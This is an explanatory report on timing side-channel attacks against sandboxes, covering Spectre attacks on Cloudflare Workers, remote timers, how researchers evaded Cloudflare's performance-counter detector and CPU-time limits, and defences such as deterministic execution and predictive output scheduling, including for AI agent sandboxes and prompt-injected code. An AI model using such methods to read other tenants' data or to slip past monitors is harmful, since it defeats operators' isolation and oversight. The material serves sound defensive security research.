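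Browser makers disabled shared memory after the discovery of Spectre and later restored it for isolated pages. *SoK*, a 2021 review of browser timers, found that switching to new defences against Spectre-type attacks had made other attacks on the processor possible again. A page without shared memory can still keep time by counting messages that it sends to itself, and Schwarz and colleagues achieved a resolution of 35 microseconds this way. Graphics processors (GPUs) also have threads and shared memory. *WebGPU-SPY* (2024) describes a counter that runs entirely on the GPU, so a sandbox with GPU access may still have a precise clock even if the provider removes ordinary threads.

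Two threads can even compare times without a counter. *PhotoFinish* (Hornetz, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) ran the operation of interest in one thread and an operation of known length in another. Each thread then wrote its own mark to the same memory location, overwriting any earlier mark, so the remaining mark showed which thread had finished last. This method distinguished cached from uncached data on 38 different processors and also worked inside the Chromium browser. With repeated measurements, it could resolve differences of a single processor cycle.

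Coarsening, freezing or jittering the clock does not stop a program from timing one thread against another, because this method never reads the clock. To prevent it, the provider has to withhold parallel threads or the memory they share. That is feasible in a language runtime built for short scripts, but many numerical libraries for Python and similar languages use threads to speed up large calculations.

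### Making the difference larger

*Speculative Buffer Overflows* (Kiriansky and Waldspurger, 2018) proposes amplifying a time difference by spreading one secret bit over many memory locations. If each location takes 100 nanoseconds longer to read when it is not cached, reading 1,024 uncached locations takes about 102 microseconds longer, slightly more than one tick of a 100-microsecond clock. Kiriansky and Waldspurger concluded that coarser clocks only slow such attacks down.

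Xiao and Ainsworth showed that an attacker can time an event without a second thread or many repetitions of that event. Modern processors execute independent instructions from the same thread at the same time, so Xiao and Ainsworth raced the operation of interest against a series of instructions of known length. The outcome left a small difference in the contents of the processor's cache. The program then read memory in a repeating pattern that was fast after one outcome and slow after the other. Each round preserved the cache difference, so the gap in running time kept growing.

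The race could tell apart operations whose running times differed by 0.5 to 3 nanoseconds. In Chrome, the researchers used a version of it to read data outside an array's bounds at 4,300 bits per second, with over 88% accuracy. They counted an attack as successful if it worked with a 5-microsecond clock, but state that most also work with a 100-millisecond clock, the coarsest that any browser had used. The weaker amplifiers reach their limits sooner. One that used only arithmetic stopped increasing the timing difference after running for about 4 milliseconds, when the operating system interrupted it.

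The race also works only for very short operations. The longest operation it could time lasted about as long as 140 additions, so it could not detect a page-cache leak by timing a file read.

Xiao and Ainsworth consider blocking these races unrealistic, because processors get much of their speed from executing instructions in parallel. They argue that only isolation, which keeps secrets out of the attacker's reach, will work.

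### Asking a clock outside

A program with network access can use a server as its clock. It sends the server a message, performs the operation and sends a second message, and the server records the time between the two arrivals. The network delays both messages, so the delay largely cancels out and only its variation adds error. Shusterman and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.17 milliseconds within a university network and 0.78 milliseconds between Israel and the United States. When they added about ten times as much variation, their attacks that used a server for timing still kept most of their accuracy.

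The attacker doesn't always need a server. When a page requests an image from a domain that does not exist, the browser reports an error after one round trip to the name server, which translates domain names into network addresses. Timing with these errors had a resolution of about 2 milliseconds with a local name server and about 70 milliseconds with a public one. In another version, the attacker ran a name server, but the page contained no JavaScript. Its style rules made the browser alternate between long text searches and name lookups, so the attacker could work out how long the searches took from the times of the lookups. This identified the website 50.1% of the time on an Intel processor. A firewall that blocks web connections but allows name lookups may therefore leave a remote timer available.

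### The attack on Cloudflare Workers

Cloudflare Workers freezes its clock and allows neither threads nor shared memory, so an attacker must use amplification and a remote timer. The service is an attractive target because it runs thousands of customers' programs in one process, where a Spectre attack by one customer could read the others' data.

In *Dynamic Process Isolation*, Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues (2021) tested known ways to build a clock inside a Worker and found none with a resolution finer than 100 milliseconds. They then combined a remote timer with simple repetition and estimated that an attacker could read 2 bits per minute. They tested this on a local copy of the service, with the timer on the same machine, and assumed that every attempt to read a bit succeeded. The default 50-millisecond limit on running time would have prevented the attack.

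*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) describes a much faster attack that worked on the live service. The research dates from 2024 and early 2025. Cloudflare employed two of the researchers and cooperated with the work.

In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen first had to get around a limit of 30 seconds of processor time per run. They used a type of Worker for long-lived connections, which got a new allowance with each incoming message, and kept single runs going for between five and more than 20 hours. They also had to get into the victim's process. They found this easy because a Worker that called the victim's program usually caused it to start in the same process.

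Schwarzl and colleagues tested several remote timers by measuring delays of known length, with 5,000 readings per delay. The table gives the median readings for the four timers that an attacker could set up, and the standard deviation for a true delay of 1 millisecond. All figures are in milliseconds.

| Remote timer | True delay 0.1 | True delay 0.5 | True delay 1 | True delay 2 | Standard deviation at 1 |
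|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Worker | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0.334 |
| A long-lived Worker on the same machine | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0.481 |
| An Amazon server about 1,200 km away | 0.132 | 0.568 | 1.091 | 2.122 | 0.446 |
| A container on the same machine | 0.116 | 0.573 | 1.100 | 2.125 | 0.259 |

The first two timers used Cloudflare's frozen clock. It updates when a message arrives, so one Worker can supply the time to another that is computing. The distant server's medians were almost as accurate as those of the container next to the attacker, though its readings varied more.

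None of these timers could detect a single cache miss, which adds only a few nanoseconds. An amplifier of the kind used in *Hacky Racers* enlarged the difference to about 400 microseconds before interrupts on the busy server destroyed the cache contents it relied on. The researchers therefore repeated the whole sequence so that the gaps added up, and an interrupted round contributed less to the total but did not ruin the measurement. Over 28 hours, the median gap between hits and misses was 1.17 milliseconds, and 5 to 40 readings were enough to identify a bit. At 400 microseconds per round, a 100-millisecond gap on such a server would take about 250 full rounds, so a clock with 100-millisecond resolution would still slow an attacker considerably.

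### Twelve bits per second

The attack read up to 12 bits per second, 360 times the rate estimated in 2021, with an average accuracy of 99.16%. At that rate, reading a 128-bit key would take about 11 seconds instead of 64 minutes. On average, about one bit would be wrong, and an attacker could often correct it by trying small changes to the key.

The researchers measured this rate on 128 bytes of system code whose contents they already knew and whose memory address Cloudflare had given them. They then ran the complete attack, including the search for the data, against a login token they had placed in their own Worker. The rate and accuracy were similar. They did not read any customer's data.

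The researchers tested the attack under favourable conditions. They ran it at night, when the processors were 10% to 25% busy, kept the attacker and the victim on one chosen machine, and used the container on that machine as the timer. Cloudflare's servers also use very similar AMD processors, so an attack prepared on one is likely to work on others. Preparation failed more often when the machine was busy, but the researchers consider slower attacks feasible at any hour. An attacker can also choose a data centre where it is night.

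Cloudflare found no sign that anyone else had used the attack in the previous three years. This is only moderately reassuring, because the company's detector had missed the researchers' own attack.

### Why the detector missed it

The 2021 study led Cloudflare to adopt a detector based on performance counters, which record events inside the processor. A Spectre attack makes the processor wrongly predict which instructions come next unusually often. The detector divided the number of wrong predictions by a measure of how much the program's instructions moved around in memory, and put suspicious programs in separate processes. In tests on the live service, it flagged only 0.61% of harmless programs.

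The defence had two weaknesses. It moved a program only after the current run had ended, so an attacker whose run lasted several hours could read a great deal before then. The messages to the remote timer also made the processor execute a lot of networking code, which increased the denominator of the detector's ratio and made the attack look like an ordinary program that communicates frequently.

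Cloudflare has since changed the detector to deal with long runs and frequent communication. Long runs are easier to handle because a detector can check a program while it is still running. But an attacker can always add more communication, which Schwarzl and colleagues regard as a basic limit of the approach. Schwarzl and Pedersen report that Cloudflare is considering treating repeated messages around heavy computation as a warning sign. AI-written code that alternates between calculations and calls to another service could trigger a false alarm, but the code would then just run in a separate process.

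### Keeping other tenants' data out of reach

Cloudflare also made it harder for a program to read another customer's memory, which would protect the data even from an attacker with a perfect clock.

One fix uses the V8 sandbox, a feature of the JavaScript engine. Programs normally contain full memory addresses, and the attack used these to direct the processor to other customers' data. The V8 sandbox replaces most of them with distances from a fixed starting point, which can reach only an area of 8 gibibytes. Schwarzl and colleagues confirmed in a local test that this stopped their attack. Some types of data still contain full addresses, and other variants of the attack may work, so the sandbox is only a partial defence against Spectre. It also uses up address space. A Linux process on most current servers has 128 tebibytes, enough for at most 16,384 such areas, so Cloudflare had to pack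 them tightly.

The other repair, which Cloudflare deployed in September 2025, uses memory protection keys. The processor labels each region of memory with a key, and a thread can read the region only if it has permission for that key. Corry and Gupta explain in *Safe in the sandbox* that a processor offers up to 15 keys, of which about 12 were available to separate customers. If each customer's program gets a random key, any two programs have different keys in 11 of 12 cases, so the hardware blocks about 92% of reads between them.

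The remaining 8% matters because so many customers share a process. Among 2,000 programs, about 167 would have the same key as the attacker. An attacker who can start new Workers might also keep doing so until one receives the victim's key. Cloudflare now assigns keys in rotation, so that no two sandboxes within 32 gibibytes of each other have the same one. According to Corry and Gupta, this gives full protection against an attacker who corrupts an array inside the V8 sandbox, because such an array can reach no further than 32 gibibytes. Rotation does not rule out an attack with a Spectre variant that can read any address.

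The keys' protection also depends on whether the processor enforces them while it is working ahead. Kiriansky and Waldspurger warned in 2018 that processors vulnerable to the related Meltdown attack might not, but they did not count AMD's processors as vulnerable. Schwarzl and colleagues argue that the keys block their attack, but they report no test of the keys alone.

### Slowing a remote timer

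Schwarzl and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot prevent remote timing if an attacker is allowed to connect to outside hosts. The provider could still slow the attack by releasing the sandbox's messages at random moments, as fuzzy time did.

If these delays made the remote timer's readings vary 100 times as much, the attacker would need a time difference 100 times as large. In the researchers' tests, the difference grew in proportion to the length of the amplification, so each bit would take roughly 100 times as long to read. The rate would fall from 12 bits per second to about 7 per minute, and a 128-bit key would take about 18 minutes. Random delays can therefore protect data that exist only briefly, but not a key that stays in memory all day. They would also add tens of milliseconds to every request from legitimate code.

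### Sandboxes with little or no network access

Cutting off the network removes the remote timer, and some AI tool sandboxes start without network access. In March 2026 Cloudflare launched Dynamic Workers, which run AI-generated code in the same kind of runtime as ordinary Workers, according to *Cloudflare says containers are too slow for AI agent sandboxing*. Collab365's *Cloudflare launches 100x faster sandbox for AI-generated code* reports that Dynamic Workers have no outbound internet access by default.

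The evidence that this prevents precise timing is limited. The 2021 test on Workers found no local clock finer than 100 milliseconds, but it came before *Hacky Racers* and covered only a runtime without threads. A container that runs native code usually offers threads and a readable processor counter, so disconnecting it from the network does not remove its clock.

Even a sandbox without network access eventually returns a result, so an attacker who started the program as a customer can time each call from outside and get one measurement per call. At 5 to 40 measurements per bit, a 128-bit key would take 640 to 5,120 calls, or fewer with more amplification. An outsider who gets code into the sandbox through prompt injection normally can't see when the result arrives. Blocking network access should therefore work better against injected code than against a hostile customer, but none of these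 studies tested either case.

A ban also does not stop two cooperating programs on the same computer from exchanging data. Schwarz and colleagues sent data from a virtual machine with no network hardware to a web page open on the host. The program in the virtual machine affected how quickly the page could read main memory, and the page timed its reads.

In some sandboxes, a broker program outside the sandbox forwards requests to approved services. Each reply can act as a clock tick, and an approved service can serve as a remote timer if the attacker can see when requests arrive, as might be possible on a public message board. The broker can prevent the use of name lookups for timing by looking up only approved names itself, and it can release requests and replies at random times. These studies did not measure how precise a clock the code could still build.

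## Running code without access to real time

Attackers can get around coarse and frozen clocks because their code can still measure real time in other ways, for example by using a second thread or messaging an outside server. Deterministic execution aims to close all these routes. A program that starts with the same files and receives the same inputs runs the same instructions in the same order every time and gets the same clock readings. To make this possible, the system replaces the real clock with virtual time, which advances as the program progresses.

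### A clock driven by the program's progress

The simplest measure of a program's progress is the number of instructions it has executed. *Operator, can you hear me?* (2026) describes an emulator for phone modem software that advances virtual time by one millisecond for every 125,000 instructions, however long the computer takes to run them.

A repeatable clock can still reveal real time. *OneBarrier* (2026), a system that helps servers recover from crashes, uses a clock that advances only when an input arrives, by the real time since the previous input. OneBarrier records these advances to repeat the run exactly, but code that reads the clock during the first run still gets real time at every input, much as on Cloudflare Workers. Other record-and-replay systems have the same weakness. *Themis* (2026) contrasts them with platforms that remove the variation from the start, and only the second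 approach can prevent a timing leak.

An attacker's program can test whether a piece of data is in the processor's cache by reading the processor counter before and after reading the data. On a 3.2 GHz processor, an uncached read adds about 320 cycles to the difference between the two readings. Under virtual time, the counter gives the number of instructions executed so far. If the first reading is 5,000,000, the memory access is instruction 5,000,001 and the second reading is 5,000,002, whether or not the data were in the cache. Averaging a million attempts doesn't help, because every attempt gives the same difference.

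Counting in a second thread does not let the program measure real time, because a deterministic system switches between threads after a fixed number of instructions. The count is therefore the same however long those instructions take. Amplification fails too, because it lengthens only the real running time, which the program cannot read.

### What an outsider can still measure

Virtual time hides a delay from the program but does not remove it. A program that reads a million uncached memory locations still takes about 100 milliseconds longer than if they were all cached, and an outside observer who times the program's answer can measure the difference. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting the long-term memory of AI agents, has an interface that never returns a clock reading, but delays that an outside party can observe are beyond its scope.

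An outsider who doesn't know when the program started learns nothing from the timing of a single message, unless the program reads the clock before branching on a secret and includes the reading in the message. Bastys and colleagues built a monitor that blocks such messages. Virtual time would make the reading useless to the outsider. But a customer who starts a tool call already knows the starting time, so the provider must also control when it releases the output.

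### Deterland

Wu and Ford (2015), in *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland*, combined virtual time with scheduled output. Deterland is a hypervisor that runs unmodified Linux systems and their programs. It intercepts every hardware clock read and returns a value based on the instruction count. It also delivers timer interrupts at fixed instruction counts and keeps all other hardware interrupts from reaching the virtual machine.

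Counting instructions exactly is difficult on Intel processors. The processor can signal when a counter reaches a limit, but the signal arrives about 80 instructions late on average, and up to about 250 late in Wu and Ford's tests. Deterland therefore stops the virtual machine 250 instructions early and runs the rest one at a time. Cock, Ge and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of measurements on the seL4 kernel and found that imprecise signals also made scheduling by instruction count less effective on newer processors.

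Deterland divides both virtual and real time into intervals, for example of 1 millisecond, and handles input and output in three steps:

1. During an interval of virtual time, the hypervisor collects the program's disk and network requests without carrying them out.
2. When the interval ends, the hypervisor passes the requests on as one bundle. A component outside the virtual machine starts them at the next boundary between real-time intervals.
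3. The same component collects the replies and delivers them together at a later boundary.

The contents of each bundle depend only on the program and its earlier inputs. The hardware's speed can affect only whether the bundle is ready at a given boundary, so an outsider learns at most one bit per interval. The program can learn from its replies that it missed a boundary, but an outsider could already see that. The leak is at most 1,000 bits per second with 1-millisecond intervals and at most 10 with 100-millisecond intervals.

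With 1-millisecond intervals, Wu and Ford estimated the actual leak at around 100 bits per second by counting missed boundaries, many of which probably had nothing to do with a secret. The provider can eliminate the leak by setting the virtual processor so slow that it never misses a boundary, but then the real processor is idle much of the time.

The limit of 1,000 bits per second is too loose to rule out attacks like the one on Cloudflare Workers, which read 12 bits per second. That attack enlarged a cache timing difference to about 1.17 milliseconds, which could be enough to make a program miss a 1-millisecond boundary. An interval of 100 milliseconds would lower the limit to slightly below the attack's rate.

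The table compares Deterland with KVM, a standard Linux hypervisor.

| Workload | 1-millisecond interval | Longer intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific computing | Little slowdown | Little change |
| Finding prime numbers | 30% overhead from exact instruction counting | 5% at 100 milliseconds |
| Network transfers | Up to 50% less throughput | Unpredictable for TCP, the usual internet protocol |
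| Disk requests sent without waiting for replies | About 50% less throughput | Unchanged until 100 milliseconds, then lower |
| Disk requests sent one after another | 10 times slower | Almost stops above 10 milliseconds |
| Databases | Up to 60% less throughput | MySQL unusable at 10 milliseconds |

Each input or output operation takes two to three intervals, so programs that wait for one reply before sending the next request slow down the most. Wu and Ford attribute the 50% loss on the other disk test to a slow driver rather than to the defence. They recommend an interval of around 1 millisecond for existing programs, so the setting with acceptable speed also has the weaker guarantee.

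### StopWatch

In *Mitigating Access-Driven Timing Channels in Clouds using StopWatch*, Li, Gao and Reiter run three copies of every virtual machine on different computers, placed so that no other customer's machine shares a computer with more than one copy. When an event such as an incoming packet occurs, StopWatch takes the median of its timings at the three copies and uses it for all of them.

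Suppose a packet arrives at 5.0 milliseconds on one copy and 5.2 on another, while the third copy shares a computer with the victim. If the victim is busy and delays the third copy's packet to 9 milliseconds, the median arrival time is 5.2 milliseconds. If the victim is idle and that packet arrives at 5.1, the median is 5.1. The victim can therefore shift the median only between the other two copies' arrival times.

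StopWatch only reduces the leak, and Wu and Ford object that it sets no limit on what remains, since an attacker can still learn something by probing several of the victim's machines. StopWatch also applies the median to output timing, which makes it harder for an outsider to draw conclusions.

Every job has to run three times. Incoming packets are also delayed much more than outgoing ones, so a service that mostly sends data slows down less than one that mostly receives it. For a provider that already runs its processors near their limit, running three copies would take up far more processing capacity than Deterland's slowdown on most computing tasks.

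### DetTrace

*Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues, 2020) describes DetTrace, a container system designed to make software produce identical results on different computers. It needs to run only one copy of the software. DetTrace intercepts each program's system calls and replaces any result that could vary. Its clock counts how many times a process has requested the time, so the number of instructions run between two readings doesn't affect it. The processor counter works similarly, and DetTrace also replaces file timestamps.

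The slowdown depends mainly on how often a program calls the operating system. Building software packages took 3.49 times as long overall. A biology program that mostly computed was less than 2% slower with 16 processes, but another that often wrote output took 6.2 times as long.

DetTrace is not, and was not meant to be, a complete defence against timing attacks. It cannot intercept the instructions that some processors have for grouping memory operations. An interrupt can make such a group fail, so a hostile program could use the failures to detect real time. DetTrace also does not control when its output is released, so an outsider can still time the whole job.

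Meta (2022) later developed the idea into Hermit, a tool it uses to find bugs that appear only in some runs. Hermit also sets its clock by the program's progress, and it ran more than 90% of the test programs that Meta tried. But Meta guarantees identical runs only for programs without external network access.

### Predictive mitigation

Deterland keeps the same interval after a missed boundary, so its limit on the total leak grows in proportion to running time. Predictive mitigation lengthens the interval after each miss, which makes this limit grow much more slowly. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) showed that this general approach of delaying output can keep the leak within any chosen limit, but slows the system.

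Suppose the server plans to release one output every q seconds. If an output is ready early, the server holds it until its slot. If an output misses its slot, the server doubles the gap between all later slots. An observer who knows these rules can predict every release except the misses, so only the times of the misses can reveal anything.

The k-th miss cannot come before q + 2q + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹q = (2ᵏ − 1)q seconds. A run of T seconds can therefore have at most log₂(T/q + 1) misses. Each miss falls on one of at most T/q moments or does not happen, which gives at most T/q + 1 possibilities. Multiplying the possibilities for all the misses gives the largest number of release patterns, and the logarithm of that number is the leak in bits:

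leak ≤ [log₂(T/q + 1)]²

In its published form, the bound for a doubling schedule grows with the square of the logarithm of running time. It assumes the starting interval and the doubling rule don't depend on the secret, and the observer learns nothing from the contents of the outputs. It also assumes the program has something to send in every slot unless it is late. Otherwise an idle program would cause misses too, and the server would have to send empty messages to avoid them.

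With a starting interval of 100 milliseconds, one hour contains 36,000 intervals. The base-2 logarithm of 36,000 is about 15.1, so at most 15 misses can occur, and the leak is at most 15 × 15.1, or about 227 bits. The limit for a day is about 375 bits. A fixed interval of 100 milliseconds, as in Deterland, would allow up to 36,000 bits in an hour and 864,000 in a day.

A limit of 227 bits still exceeds the length of a 128-bit key. But reaching it would make the service useless, because after 15 misses the outputs would be 55 minutes apart. A provider could instead stop any program after its fifth miss, when the gap reaches 3.2 seconds. This would lower the one-hour limit to about 76 bits, but it would also stop legitimate programs that have a few slow steps.

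*Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extends the method to services that answer requests from several clients. The server can base its predictions on any public information, which might include when a request arrived. Predictions can then follow the real workload more closely, and the schedule doesn't have to lengthen just because nobody sent a request.

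### Why a small leak can still identify someone

A limit on the total number of bits leaked may not protect every secret equally. In *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, Wei, Harris and colleagues tried to use loading times alone to identify which of 200 websites a user had loaded in Chrome. They had eight timings of the site they were trying to identify, and counted the attack as successful if the right site was among their first three guesses.

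Without a defence, attackers identified the correct website 69.8% of the time. Predictive mitigation, which held each result until the next point on a doubling schedule, reduced this to 10.7%. But attackers could still identify nearly 9% of the websites more than 90% of the time. This is consistent with the bound on leaked information, because identifying one of 200 equally likely websites takes only 7.6 bits.

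The exposed websites were often those whose loading times were close to a point on the schedule. If a page takes about 4 seconds and the schedule has points at 4 and 8 seconds, some visits will end at 4 and others at 8. Few other pages produce that mixture, so the defence can make such a page easier to recognise. Users and developers can't easily tell in advance which inputs will be affected.

Random delays also protected some programs better than others. In the same study, delays tuned for a program that analyses networks reduced the attack's success rate on that program from 56.5% to 17%, but with the same delays the attack still succeeded 41.5% of the time on the browser. A tool sandbox runs many different programs, so a provider would have to check the worst cases as well as the average.

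### What breaks in a tool process

**Threads.** Deterland gives each virtual machine only one virtual processor, and DetTrace runs a process's threads one at a time. In Navarro Leija and colleagues' tests, training two small image-recognition models with DetTrace took 17.49 and 11.94 times as long as normal training on 16 processor cores, but only 1.51 and 1.08 times as long as normal training on a single thread. Nearly all of the slowdown therefore came from not running threads in parallel.

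Some threaded programs don't run under DetTrace. It switches threads only when one starts, ends or makes a system call, so a thread that loops while it waits for another can block the other thread forever. Of 15,761 packages that normally built without errors, 12,130 also built under DetTrace. The other 23% used unsupported features or ran out of time. Waiting loops alone stopped 876 Java packages.

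DetTrace rejects the sockets used for network connections. Deterland allows network connections but delays each exchange. If each request takes two to three 10-millisecond intervals longer, an agent's script that makes 200 requests one after another takes 4 to 6 seconds longer. The delays also disrupt the algorithms that TCP uses to adjust its sending speed. Wu and Ford found most of these algorithms "basically unusable" and suggested moving this adjustment from the virtual machine to the hypervisor.

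To open a secure web connection, a program checks that the current date falls within the validity period of the server's certificate. If virtual time starts in 1970, every current certificate appears not yet valid. The provider can avoid this by starting the virtual clock at today's date, but the clock may still drift from the real date during a long job.

*ProgramDistill* (2026), a system for replaying coding tasks for AI agents, sets the application's clock to the date of the original recording and then lets it run at normal speed. Durations and time limits still work, so this helps with reproducibility but does not prevent timing leaks. The application could also reject a live website's certificate if it was issued after the recording.

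Secure connections also need unpredictable random numbers, but deterministic execution normally supplies predictable ones. DetTrace can pass real random numbers to programs that need them and record the values for later runs.

An agent may not notice that its clock is wrong. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes a test in which an agent accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. An agent that reads virtual time could therefore use the wrong date when it books a meeting or decides whether a document is current.

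DetTrace makes alarms go off immediately, so a job with a 30-second timeout could end at once. OneBarrier delays timeouts instead, because its clock stops while a server is idle and the server detects that something has expired only when the next request arrives.

The provider also needs a time limit, measured in real time, to stop programs that never finish. Stopping a program at that limit reveals that it had not finished. Bastys and colleagues accept this leak in their security definition because forbidding it would rule out many useful programs.

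The same GPU program can produce slightly different outputs each time it runs. A GPU runs thousands of operations in parallel and may combine their results in a different order each time. The order can change the answer because computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic. In double precision, for example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

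Those differences could carry timing information, and counting CPU instructions does not control them. Deterland gives virtual machines no direct access to devices, and Navarro Leija and colleagues ran their machine-learning tests only on the CPU. A provider could run GPU work outside the deterministic sandbox and return the results on a schedule, but it would still have to fix the order of the calculations to get identical results.

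### Use in agent sandboxes

No agent sandbox publicly described in 2025 or 2026 is known to use virtual time or predictive mitigation against timing leaks. The closest commercial technology is Antithesis's deterministic hypervisor, which runs a customer's whole system on a single processor core. Antithesis sells it for finding software bugs, including bugs in code written by agents, not for keeping one tenant's secrets from another.

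Some tool calls could run under virtual time with little slowdown, such as a short script that processes a file on one thread, needs no network and returns a single result. The provider could then hold the result until a scheduled time. An agent that installs packages, calls several websites and tests a program on many cores would run too slowly or fail under these methods, so it would need separate hardware or one of the weaker clock defences.

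## What logging and monitoring lose

A program usually timestamps its log entries with the same clock that hostile code in that program would read. A provider that coarsens, freezes or replaces this clock therefore also degrades the logs that engineers use to find faults and investigate break-ins. How much this hinders the engineers depends on what they use the timestamps for.

### Four uses of a timestamp

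| Use | What it needs | What can replace a precise time |
|---|---|---|
| Putting events in order | A clock grain smaller than the gap between events | A sequence number |
| Measuring durations | An error much smaller than the duration | Nothing for a single event; averaging for repeated ones |
| Matching records from different machines | Clocks that agree more closely than the events are spaced | An identifier that both machines record |
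| Proving when something happened | A correct date and time, and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed | Nothing, but seconds are often precise enough |

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute NIST, warns that coarse timestamps can make the order of audit records uncertain. Suppose a program records an event every 0.2 milliseconds, but its clock has a resolution of 1 millisecond. Events at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 milliseconds all get the timestamp 0, and the next five get the timestamp 1. If a log system later merges or sorts the entries by time alone, each group of five could come out in any of 120 orders.

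Numbering events from a single counter restores their order and reveals missing entries, but it does not restore the time between them. The first and fifth events have the same timestamp, although they were 0.8 milliseconds apart. The fifth and sixth have timestamps 1 millisecond apart, although the true gap was 0.2 milliseconds. If one gap had doubled, four events instead of five would share a timestamp, but the log would not show which gap had grown. An engineer can still measure the average gap accurately, because 1,000 gaps last 200 milliseconds and the timestamps measure that total to within 1 millisecond. An attacker can also use repetition to average out timing errors.

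When log records come from different machines, differences between the machines' clocks often obscure the order of events more than timestamp resolution does. If each clock may be wrong by up to 10 milliseconds in either direction, two events must be more than 20 milliseconds apart before their timestamps reliably show which came first. A timestamp resolution of 1 millisecond raises that to about 21 milliseconds, but a resolution of 100 milliseconds raises it to about 120.

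### Tracing code on a frozen clock

To find slow code, developers often use a trace, which divides a request into timed steps called spans. On Cloudflare Workers, where the clock stops while code computes, a span can show 0 milliseconds however long the computation took. Cloudflare's *Known limitations*, last updated in August 2026, still lists this problem. In June, Cloudflare's *Workers tracing now supports custom spans* (2026) announced that developers can put a span around the exact function they suspect, but that span may still show 0.

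The frozen clock can also make the wrong step look slow. Suppose a request spends 70 milliseconds parsing a file and 10 sorting the results, then waits 20 for a reply from another server. The developer's spans for parsing and sorting both show 0. If the developer also times the call to the other server, that span should show 100 milliseconds, because its start time comes from a clock that has not moved since before the parsing began, and the whole delay appears to come from the network.

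Cloudflare has supplied some of the missing information since April 2025, when it began showing customers each run's processor time and total duration (*CPU time and Wall time now published for Workers Invocations*, 2025). In the example, these figures would be about 80 and 100 milliseconds, so a customer could tell that computation caused most of the delay, but not whether to fix the parsing or the sorting.

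The frozen clock may cause more problems for other companies' tracing tools. The GitHub bug report *Spans not exported for requests without IO operations in Cloudflare Workers* describes an open-source library that exported no spans for requests without input or output. Matching a Worker's trace with another company's records is also difficult, because Cloudflare does not yet pass its trace identifiers to outside services. Developers without another shared identifier must match the records by time.

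AI agents should lose less timing information than ordinary programs. Most of their steps are calls to models and tools, which count as input or output, so the clock advances between them. In August 2026 Cloudflare added spans for agents' actions to the same tracing system (InfoQ, 2026). These are meant to expose failures that a success code can hide, such as choosing the wrong tool, giving a subagent outdated information or wasting tokens on repeated attempts. The spans still show the order of the calls and most of the waiting time, but not a slow calculation between two calls.

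### Measuring performance on a coarse clock

Web developers have a milder version of this problem, because browsers round their clocks instead of freezing them. If a function always takes 0.05 milliseconds, a clock with 1-millisecond resolution measures it as 0 about 95% of the time and as 1 millisecond the other 5%.

The average of these readings is still correct, but the median is 0 and the 99th percentile is 1 millisecond, even though every run took the same time. This is a problem for performance monitoring, which often relies on percentiles because an average can hide a few very slow responses. Reducing the standard error of the average to 10% of the true duration takes 1,900 readings on a 1-millisecond clock and 100 on a 100-microsecond clock.

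A developer can time a 50-microsecond function with a 1-millisecond clock by running it a thousand times in a row. The runs take 50 milliseconds in total, which the clock measures to within 2%. But a fault that occurs once, on one user's computer, gives only a single reading. A 300-millisecond freeze would still be obvious on that clock, but a half-millisecond delay might not appear. With Firefox's strongest privacy setting, the clock ticks only every 100 milliseconds. Six animation frames normally appear between ticks, so a page could not use the clock to detect a single missed frame.

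### Monitoring by intervals and counters

Security monitors often look for events that happen too frequently, so they divide the number of events by the elapsed time. If the clock has grain g, the difference between two readings can be off by up to g. For an interval of 50 milliseconds, a 1-millisecond grain causes an error of at most 2%. With a 100-millisecond grain, both readings are often the same, so the measured time is zero and the monitor cannot calculate a rate.

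Time intervals can also mislead a monitor with a precise clock if the attacker controls how fast the computer runs. *TEEcorrelate*, by Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues, describes an example from trusted execution environments, which use hardware to protect a program or virtual machine from the company that runs the server. A dishonest company could interrupt a protected virtual machine after every instruction and observe the effects. To detect this, Intel's TDX, one such environment, checked for suspiciously little progress between interruptions, partly by measuring elapsed time. Luca Wilke and colleagues got past an early version by lowering the processor's frequency, which makes each instruction take longer.

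Other monitors use the processor's performance counters, which providers read to move work away from overloaded processors and to catch attacks. One detector reads them every 100 milliseconds to look for Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory by rapidly accessing nearby locations. Cloudflare uses seven counters in its Spectre detector.

The hardware performance counters used for monitoring can also leak secrets. The host can read them while AMD's protected virtual machines run, and researchers used the readings to recover an RSA key in about seven minutes. Intel hides the counters from the host while protected code runs, which stops the leak but also prevents the provider from monitoring that code. Researchers have shown that attackers can hide cache attacks and Rowhammer inside Intel's protected programs. AMD plans to hide its counters too.

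### Blurring the counters

TEEcorrelate is a proposed hardware change that would let the host keep reading the counters, but less precisely. It has two parts.

The first part limits how often the readings change. The host gets new counts only after the virtual machine has executed a set number of instructions, normally one million. A hostile host could try to fill most of this window with interrupts whose effects it can predict, leaving only a small piece of secret code to measure. To prevent this, each interrupt the host sends lengthens the window.

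The second part adds a random error of up to 1,024 in either direction. Small errors are much more common than large ones, and the reported count never goes down. On a recorded series of cache misses, the errors averaged about 0.001, so the long-run total remained accurate.

An attacker can still average the errors out, but the number of measurements needed grows with the square of the range of errors. To tell with 81% confidence whether a count rose by one, an attacker needs 165 measurements when the range is 64 wide and 166,077 when it is 2,048 wide, the recommended setting. Weissteiner and colleagues calculated the effect of the recommended setting on four published attacks.

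| What the attack recovers or breaks | Time without the defence | Time with TEEcorrelate |
|---|---|---|
| A one-time login code | 18 seconds | 34.7 days |
| The key that generates login codes | 0.58 seconds | 285.4 days |
| An RSA key | 7.15 minutes | 824.6 days |
| HQC, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers | 6.13 minutes | 27.0 days |

These figures are calculated because no processor has the feature yet. They assume an attacker who knows everything except the secret and can stop the virtual machine after any instruction, so a real attack would probably take longer. The protection is strongest for the login code, which expires after 30 seconds. A key used for years would still be at risk from an attacker who could measure for months, although the victim might notice the constant interruptions.

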